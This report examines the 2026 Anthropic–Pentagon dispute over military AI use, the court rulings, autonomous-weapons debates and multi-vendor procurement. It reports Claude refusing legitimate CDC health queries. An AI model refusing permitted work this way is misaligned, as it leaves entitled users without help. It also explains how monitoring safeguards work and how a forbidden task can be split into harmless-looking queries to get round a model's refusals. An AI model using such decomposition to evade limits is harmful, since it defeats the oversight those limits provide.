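The revision that Trump ordered in June was due by 3 September 2026, with annual reviews after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the command's planners now have deadlines.

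Critics can answer that these rules don't cover most of what commercial models do. A language model that ranks targets or drafts strike plans is decision support, which falls outside the directive's reviews and tests. The Pentagon official also told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive doesn't support this claim, since it sets out how the military may approve autonomous weapons.

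The Pentagon can also set aside its own rules more easily than it can a law. Hegseth's strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Even without a waiver, staff may not follow the rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow its guidelines.

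Supporters of "any lawful use" have a good reply to part of this. No Pentagon board can waive the law of armed conflict, which governs a strike even when the directive does not cover the software behind it. If the Pentagon's own rules have gaps, the government can close them without handing the job to a company. Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 revision and has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but would like Congress to put into law the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate draft would put the directive's review process into law and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check the systems. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

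The reply is weaker on timing, because courts and investigators usually establish a commander's responsibility after people have died, while a limit built into a model takes effect before the strike.

### Faster and better-informed targeting wins wars

Hegseth's strategy summarises this argument as "speed wins". The side that finds and destroys the other's launchers first loses fewer of its own people, and staff who can check more sources in the same time make fewer mistakes. AI models provide both speed and information. A company that keeps its model out of targeting therefore causes more soldiers to die, and perhaps more civilians too. When the strategy came out, Michael said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The White House memorandum promises precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

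In the orchard example, a model might find last week's report that a family has moved into the farmhouse. The commander could then wait until the lorry had driven further down the road.

The strategy also calls for the department to get models faster, within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. He gave no evidence for this, and which danger is greater probably depends on the task. A flawed model will waste some fuel if it drafts fuel orders, but it could cause a missile strike on the wrong house if it ranks targets.

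Faster targeting also reduces mistakes only if commanders use some of the time saved to check for them, and the published strategy gives officials little reason to do that. It requires them to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission, but it sets no measure of civilian harm or mistaken strikes. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, raised a broader concern, telling NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

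Defenders can fairly answer that slow targeting also has victims, because a launcher that gets away will fire again, and that staff without software also make mistakes when they hurry. A later section examines the evidence on whether AI has reduced mistakes overall, including the strike on the school in Minab.

### Rivals will not hold back

The argument from competition is that the United States can't safely give up any lawful use of its best models, because rivals are developing the same tools and will use them without restraint, and falling behind those rivals would be more dangerous than moving fast.

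There is some evidence for the first premise. Just Security cites the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without an operator. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, but gives no examples. On the second premise, a speaker at a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) compared AI to the nuclear race and put China 6 to 12 months behind.

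This argument could justify dropping almost any limit, because a rival might always drop it first. The rival can reason the same way, so each side can use the other's haste to justify its own. The nuclear comparison also supports restraint, since Washington and Moscow raced to build weapons but later agreed to limit them. And if the United States really is 6 to 12 months ahead, it could spend some of that time on testing and still be ahead.

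Supporters of "any lawful use" reply that, unlike a treaty, a company's terms bind only its own customers, not rivals such as the Chinese researchers who adapted Llama. "Any lawful use" also leaves a government free to limit itself by law, as the Senate draft would do for nuclear launches regardless of what other countries decide.

Competition with China is a good reason to insist on the disputed uses only if they would add much in combat. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepts 98 or 99 per cent of the military's uses, Fortune reported. The remaining uses include fully autonomous weapons, which can keep fighting after jamming cuts the link to their operators. In a war with heavy jamming, that one use could matter more than many of the others combined.

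## The case for limits set by the developer

A company can support the armed forces and still refuse to let them use its product for certain jobs. Supporters of such limits accept most military uses of commercial models, including intelligence analysis and help with targeting. They argue that a developer knows best how its own model fails, and that current models fail too often to choose and attack targets without a person checking.

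Anthropic made this case in a public statement in February 2026. It called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too. But it argued that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons. The company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

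The developer's claim to special knowledge has some force. Suppose its testers have noticed that its model tends to label an object a "launcher" when a radar return and a photograph disagree. An officer who has used the model for months to summarise reports might never have seen this. But the developer knows much less than the officer about the sensors, the weapons and the enemy, and the Pentagon runs its own tests on each model before using it. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to take its warnings seriously, but its right to refuse comes from a company's freedom to decline to sell.

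Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance of Americans, needs a different defence. The company worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a matter of reliability, but its main concern was that AI can assemble scattered, harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would do this better, so testing would not remove the objection. The limit on weapons, in contrast, is provisional because it rests on a judgement about the models of early 2026, which has to be made again for each new model.

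### From contract to blacklist

The best account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July its AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By then the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a top-secret clearance.

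Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", the term Hegseth made standard in January. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, traded drafts with Michael for three months and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

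A meeting on 4 December was one of two episodes that made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials there to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage terms.

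The other episode began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

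Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

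Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. If so, the ban on that use would have restricted the department little in practice. Hegseth said he objected to the principle of a company holding "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

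On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

By late February, xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon and Google was close to one, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Common Dreams. OpenAI signed on the evening of Hegseth's announcement, according to *AI 158 The Department of War*. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had just lost business to OpenAI, so his remark is weak evidence about its terms. A safety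 layer is usually software that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and its value depends on whether it can block anything and who sees its warnings.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and each sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic therefore brought two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
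| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
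| Main ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The case was about the further penalties against Anthropic, which she held were unlawful. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

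The government's conduct did much to persuade Lin, who thought it was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential days before he declared it a danger, and Michael was still negotiating after the designation. Since April, officials had also been discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model at the time.

The appeals judges were more deferential to the Pentagon from the start. In April they declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can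 Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

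The ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". By those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse some requests is manipulating the product's design to deny its function. Katsas assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought motive made no difference.

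Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceit. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced it would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, expects the ruling to discourage commercial firms from defence work.

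The rulings differ in large part because the two laws differ. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts conflict on free speech, because they drew opposite conclusions from the same sequence of events.

The appeals majority noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a $200 million contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas wrote that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Lin noted that the two bans had also been in force all along, while government customers praised Claude. She concluded that the bans alone would not have led to the penalties.

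The timing does not show whether the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing or for publicizing the refusal, because the final refusal and its publication came on the same day. Michael's memo justifying the designation is better evidence. He listed the restrictive terms, but also complained that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". That supports Lin's finding that speech was a substantial reason for the penalties, though it does not show that the Pentagon would have tolerated a refusal made in private.

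On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

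### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The evidence in California did not support this. Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. By August the government had largely dropped the claim of a back door.

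The appeals majority made a better argument, that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". So the Pentagon must accept the next version, with whatever Anthropic has trained into it, or fall behind. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, also accepted that Claude posed some "concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

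This worry is reasonable for any customer that depends on one supplier, but it concerns the next purchase, months ahead, and applies to every developer. OpenAI and xAI also train their models' behaviour, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing an "all lawful uses" clause, and neither can a rival.

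The government's supporters put more emphasis on the refusal itself. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But a written ban creates less uncertainty than an unexpected refusal, because planners know about it in advance and can use another tool for the banned use. The majority answered that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to sort permitted uses from forbidden ones across every contractor. That is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to call an openly stated contract term a threat to national security.

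### How a developer can enforce a limit

A ban in the usage terms depends on the customer's willingness to follow it. Lin found that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its military terms and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. It cannot read officers' prompts. If someone connected Claude to a drone that picks its own targets, Anthropic would probably find out only if a contractor, an official or a journalist told it. It could then object, sue or stop supplying new models.

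Asking questions can also count against a developer. A company that wanted to know whether a customer was keeping to its terms would need to make checks like Anthropic's query about the overseas operation. Michael used that query as evidence that Anthropic was a risk.

Contract terms can still restrain a customer that intends to follow them, because a lawyer who reviews a new project will read the contract. The wording therefore matters a great deal. A clause that banned autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control would forbid very little, since the Pentagon's directive does not require human approval. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover more, but its scope is unclear in places. It seems to include the drone that hunts for launchers in the valley, but probably not the gun that shoots down rockets, which is not aimed at people.

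A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This limit works on a classified network because it is part of the model, so the company does not need to monitor how the model is used. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of broader principles.

Trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A health agency's questions about a disease can look much like those of someone who wants to spread it. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. The appeals majority counted such refusals in favour of the Pentagon's case, because a user who needs an answer goes without it whatever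 the reason for the refusal.

For autonomous weapons, the greater difficulty is that the model may not recognise a forbidden use. A request to rank twelve vehicles by how likely they are to be launchers is worded the same whether a commander will study the answer or a drone will act on it. A model could refuse an explicit request to fire without human approval, but software can split the job into harmless-looking questions that don't show whether a person is checking the answers. Training is therefore poorly suited to enforcing the limit on autonomous weapons, which is the one Anthropic fought hardest to keep.

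Developers can add safeguards that run alongside the model. On the commercial version of Claude, these can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. On Claude Gov, the equivalent software only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The software might help the Pentagon supervise its own staff, but it gives Anthropic no control.

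Supplier staff on site could see more, if the contract gave them access. An engineer with a security clearance who worked alongside the targeting staff might notice that officers had stopped reading the model's explanations or that a new program was passing the model's answers straight to a weapon. But the military grants the clearance and can withdraw it, and secrecy rules may prevent the engineer from telling anyone at the company. Such staff would probably be more useful for finding faults in the model than for checking that the military followed the contract. Under the arrangement Lin described, Anthropic only supplied the model and responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

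Control over updates gives a developer more influence than any of these. A company can make the next version stricter or decline to supply it. The Pentagon can keep the old model while it looks for another, and its tests may reveal changes it dislikes. But testers cannot try every request, so they could miss a rare refusal. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models also gives them less time to find changes. The June memorandum's rule against significant unapproved changes will limit the developer's influence only as far as tests can detect those changes.

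### An odd place for the line

Anthropic's terms banned autonomous killing but allowed Claude to help people choose targets, as it reportedly did in Iran. Wiblin, who defends the company, reports that critics called its stand hypocritical, naive and anti-democratic. The charge of hypocrisy is the most relevant here. If Claude mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, a strike kills the people in it whether a drone acted on the mistake alone or a hurried commander approved it. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets alone seems to have little reason to let it list targets for people to approve.

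Supporters of these limits reply that a person who checks a model's list of targets can catch its mistakes. Suppose a model nominates 1,000 targets and is wrong about 20. An autonomous weapon that attacked them all would make 20 wrongful strikes. If commanders reviewed the list first and caught 15 of the errors, they would make five. Requiring human approval also has a practical advantage, because an investigator can check whether somebody approved a strike but would find it far harder to establish how much a model had influenced that person's decision.

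This reply works only if the commanders' checks are effective. If the commanders in the example caught just two of the errors, 18 wrongful strikes would remain, and the ban on autonomous weapons would have prevented very few deaths. Anthropic's argument about reliability would then count against letting Claude rank targets at that pace too. To know whether the checks were working, the company would need to see how long officers spent reviewing each target and how often they rejected one, and it can see neither on a classified network.

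## The case for keeping AI models out of decisions to kill

A developer's limits bind only its own customers, and the developer can drop those limits in the next contract. Some governments, humanitarian organisations and technology workers therefore want laws that keep AI out of decisions to kill, whoever builds or buys the model.

Most of them have autonomous weapons in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has urged states to agree limits on these weapons since 2015. In March the ICRC (2026) proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can adequately understand or predict, and those designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on their targets, area, scale and time of operation. Armed forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects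 were present, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. For example, a drone that hunts for launchers might be legal in an empty desert but not in a valley with a village.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also wants a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants such a treaty too. In November it counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

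Others object to AI earlier in the kill chain. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, whose software labelled objects in drone footage for people to review. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the concern extends beyond weapons that select their own targets.

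### Judgment in context

The legal argument for excluding AI models is that the law of armed conflict requires judgments a machine cannot make. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that machines may be unable to recognise non-combatants or handle unforeseen situations.

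Suppose an autonomous drone finds a launcher whose crew have climbed out with their hands up, or finds one ten minutes after a truce began. A soldier who knew either fact would have to hold fire. The drone will hold fire only if its designers thought of the case and its sensors or radio can detect it. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the military value of destroying the launcher depends on the commander's plan, which may change within the hour.

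The best reply is that people also get this wrong. A frightened soldier may shoot at someone with raised hands, while a drone has no life to protect and can wait for a clearer view. A commander can also make the legal judgment in advance. If scouts have just found the north end of the valley empty, the commander can weigh the likely harm and then send the drone there for twenty minutes to attack only launchers.

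This reply works when the place is simple and the time is short, which is roughly what the ICRC's restrictions require. It fails in a busy town over several hours, because the commander cannot foresee who will be there. The argument also depends on what machines can do, and that is changing. Unlike software that only labels vehicles, a language model can take account of a written report that a family has moved into the farmhouse. So the argument is a better case for strict limits that legislators can revisit than for a permanent ban.

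This argument applies less directly to a model that only nominates targets. The commander still makes the legal judgment but bases it on facts the model has selected, so the danger depends on how well people check those facts. A later section examines the evidence on how well they do.

### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the argument about responsibility in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. An autonomous drone might mistake a school bus for a launcher and destroy it. Its programmers would not have intended this and may even have warned that the software makes errors. The commander could not have predicted that particular choice, and punishing a drone is pointless. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, so it is wrong to use a weapon when nobody can be.

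Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander is responsible for sending the drone. An artillery officer cannot predict where each shell will land either, but still answers for the decision to fire. If tests have shown that the drone confuses buses with launchers, then sending it over a road at the end of the school day is reckless, regardless of what the drone then does. The state also owes reparation for unlawful acts by its forces, even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

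That closes most of the gap, except when the drone passed its tests, the officer followed the rules and the children died anyway. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness, so these deaths might be nobody's crime. The same is true when a careful pilot makes an honest mistake, but investigators can ask the pilot what the bus looked like from the air, and they may get no usable explanation from the drone's software. Making the weapon keep records and naming an officer who answers for each release would solve this problem without a ban, though a ban would solve it too.

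When an AI model only supports the decision to strike, there is always someone to blame for an error, because a person approved the strike. But the blame may fall on the wrong person. An officer who had thirty seconds to decide, and couldn't see where the coordinates came from, may be blamed for an error made likely by the developer or by the general who set the pace. Human approval then does more to protect the developer or the general from blame than to protect civilians.

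### Killing by calculation

The argument from dignity applies even if the machines make no mistakes. The ICRC (2022) objects that autonomous weapons replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". If such a weapon kills a man because he matches a profile, nobody has considered whether he in particular should die or had the chance to spare him. Guterres and Spoljaric call the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line".

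One reply is that war has long killed people this way. A gunner who shells a map coordinate never sees the people there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. The family in the farmhouse would presumably choose the attacker least likely to hit them, human or not. If autonomous weapons killed fewer bystanders, some people would die because of a ban based on a principle they may not share.

Supporters can answer that the gunner decided to kill whoever was at that spot, and could have refused. The commander who released the drone could also have refused, so the two cases differ in how specific the human decision was, which is a matter of degree. The objection is strongest when software picks out individual people, and much weaker when it picks out launchers, even though their crews may die too. That fits the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and only restrict the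 rest. The objection is a moral claim, though, and no test of a weapon can settle it for someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

The dignity argument also applies to some decision-support systems. Lavender, an Israeli database, reportedly rated people in Gaza as likely militants. If an officer glances at a high score from Lavender and approves the strike, the person targeted has received little more human consideration than if an autonomous weapon had selected them.

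### The treaty talks

Guterres and Spoljaric first called for specific bans and restrictions in 2023, and wanted them by 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). States have held the main talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Any new rule needs the agreement of all 128 parties to the treaty.

From 2024 a group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, drafted the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. By 4 September 2026, 76 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of that draft, including a majority of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (70 states), according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's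 128 parties agreed the next day on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights, and that delegates then worked informally all week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

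The ICRC partly agrees with Moscow. In a submission to the Secretary-General, it accepted that existing law already constrains autonomous weapons and bans some, such as those that are inherently indiscriminate, but said this law does not "hold all the answers". They therefore disagree about whether to write down more specific limits. Some arms manufacturers have also asked for greater clarity, according to Guterres and Spoljaric.

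The talks ended in a compromise. In 2027 and 2028 the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Rauf points out that the mandate avoids the word "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The deal is a small advance on the previous mandate, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument", but any one of the 128 states can still block the result because the experts must agree by consensus.

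No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but these resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 the Assembly passed one by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes first, support rose from 156 states (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) to 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

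These totals overstate the support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution only asked the convention's parties to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", and a state can vote for that without wanting to be bound by a treaty.

Supporters may eventually leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. Rauf compares this with the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States and Russia never joined that ban and would probably stay out of this one too. Such a treaty might still influence companies that want to sell the same product to many governments. Checking compliance would be difficult because a software update could allow a drone that waits for human approval one day to attack without it the next.

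### What Congress has done

The laws Congress has passed on autonomous weapons mostly require the Pentagon to report what it does. The defence act for 2024 requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on these weapons. If the Pentagon has issued the overdue revision without publishing it, the defence committees should hear of it. The act for 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision bans a weapon or requires a person to approve a strike.

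The Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further by setting requirements for the systems themselves. The senior review it would write into law covers weapons but not planning software, so it would not by itself affect a language model that ranks targets. The bill's requirement that systems record how they selected targets could have more effect if the final text applied it to such models.

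The Brennan Center says Congress has done "very little" about military AI. It wants lawmakers to restrict autonomous weapons in line with the laws of war, and to require that any AI that puts civilians' lives at risk be tested before and during use. The testing requirement would cover Maven and the language models inside it. Meeting it would take staff, and the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of this testing.

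### Where decision support falls

A separate United Nations resolution covers all military uses of AI, including decision support. It arranged three days of talks in 2026 but set no rules. The United States voted against it, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024, and called global governance an "unwelcome and unhelpful path". Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted no, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

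| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on autonomous weapons | Effect on a model that nominates targets for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC treaty proposal | Proposal | Bans some and restricts the rest | None |
| Weapons convention's instrument | Drafting due in 2027–2028 | Undecided | Probably none |
| UN resolution on military AI | Adopted | Talks only | Talks only |
| US defence acts for 2024 and 2025 | In force | Reports to Congress | None |
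| Senate draft defence bill | Committee draft | Supervision, a way to stop them, records and review | Possibly records |
| Brennan Center's proposals | Proposal | Restrictions and testing | Testing |

Under their definitions, the treaty proposals cover only autonomous weapons. They would not apply to a language model whose list of targets went to an officer first, even if the officer approved every entry within a minute. An armed force could therefore comply with such a treaty by having an officer click to approve the model's targets.

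Extending a ban to decision support would require a different line, and it is hard to see where to draw it. Software that discards empty drone footage also influences who dies, and few people would ban that. A narrower rule could forbid strikes on a person identified only by a model, and require evidence from a source the model had not processed. An investigator could check afterwards whether that evidence existed. The rule would slow down attacks on people but still let a force use AI to find launchers, and it would address the kind of targeting to which the dignity argument applies most strongly.

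## Why a military wants several AI suppliers

After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon set out to buy language models from several companies. Emil Michael, its research chief, explained at a conference on 7 May 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and never would be again, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The term comes from programming, where a single-threaded program does one thing at a time and stops if that thing gets stuck.

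In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But Claude was the only one of their models on classified networks, where the military plans strikes. Another supplier's model can serve as a backup only when the military has installed it, approved it and connected it to military data.

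### The agreements of 2026

The Pentagon found its first alternative to Anthropic before their dispute had ended. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive his ultimatum. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) dates its deal to 27 February. Google followed two months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced seven companies on 1 May and an eighth hours later.

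| Date in 2026 | Company | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February (reported) | xAI | Grok on classified systems |
| 27 February | OpenAI | Its models on a classified cloud; extra wording on surveillance followed on 2 March |
| 27 April | Google | Extension of an existing contract to classified networks |
| 1 May | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and Oracle | AI for networks that hold secret and more restricted data |

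Not all eight companies in the last row are alternatives to Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply the cloud computing that models run on, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. SpaceX is on the list because it took over xAI. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told reporters that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". The War Department said the agreements would help prevent "AI vendor lock", but its announcement didn't include contract values or dates by which each company's models would be running.

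The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, a month longer than President Trump had allowed. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It finished the switch by early October, and ChatGPT and Grok appear to have replaced Claude in Maven.

### What a second supplier protects against

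The plainest reason for a military to have several AI suppliers is that it can keep working if it loses one. A supplier may go bankrupt, decline the next contract or lose the government's trust. The Pentagon banned Anthropic, its only AI supplier for classified work, in the same week that it went to war with Iran. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic. Michael feared that the software might go down, or refuse a request, in the middle of an operation. A Reuters article of 19 March, carried by the radio station WDEZ, reports that without a backup, some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel.

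A sole supplier can also fall behind its competitors, leaving officers without a better model to use. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading company changes every month or so.

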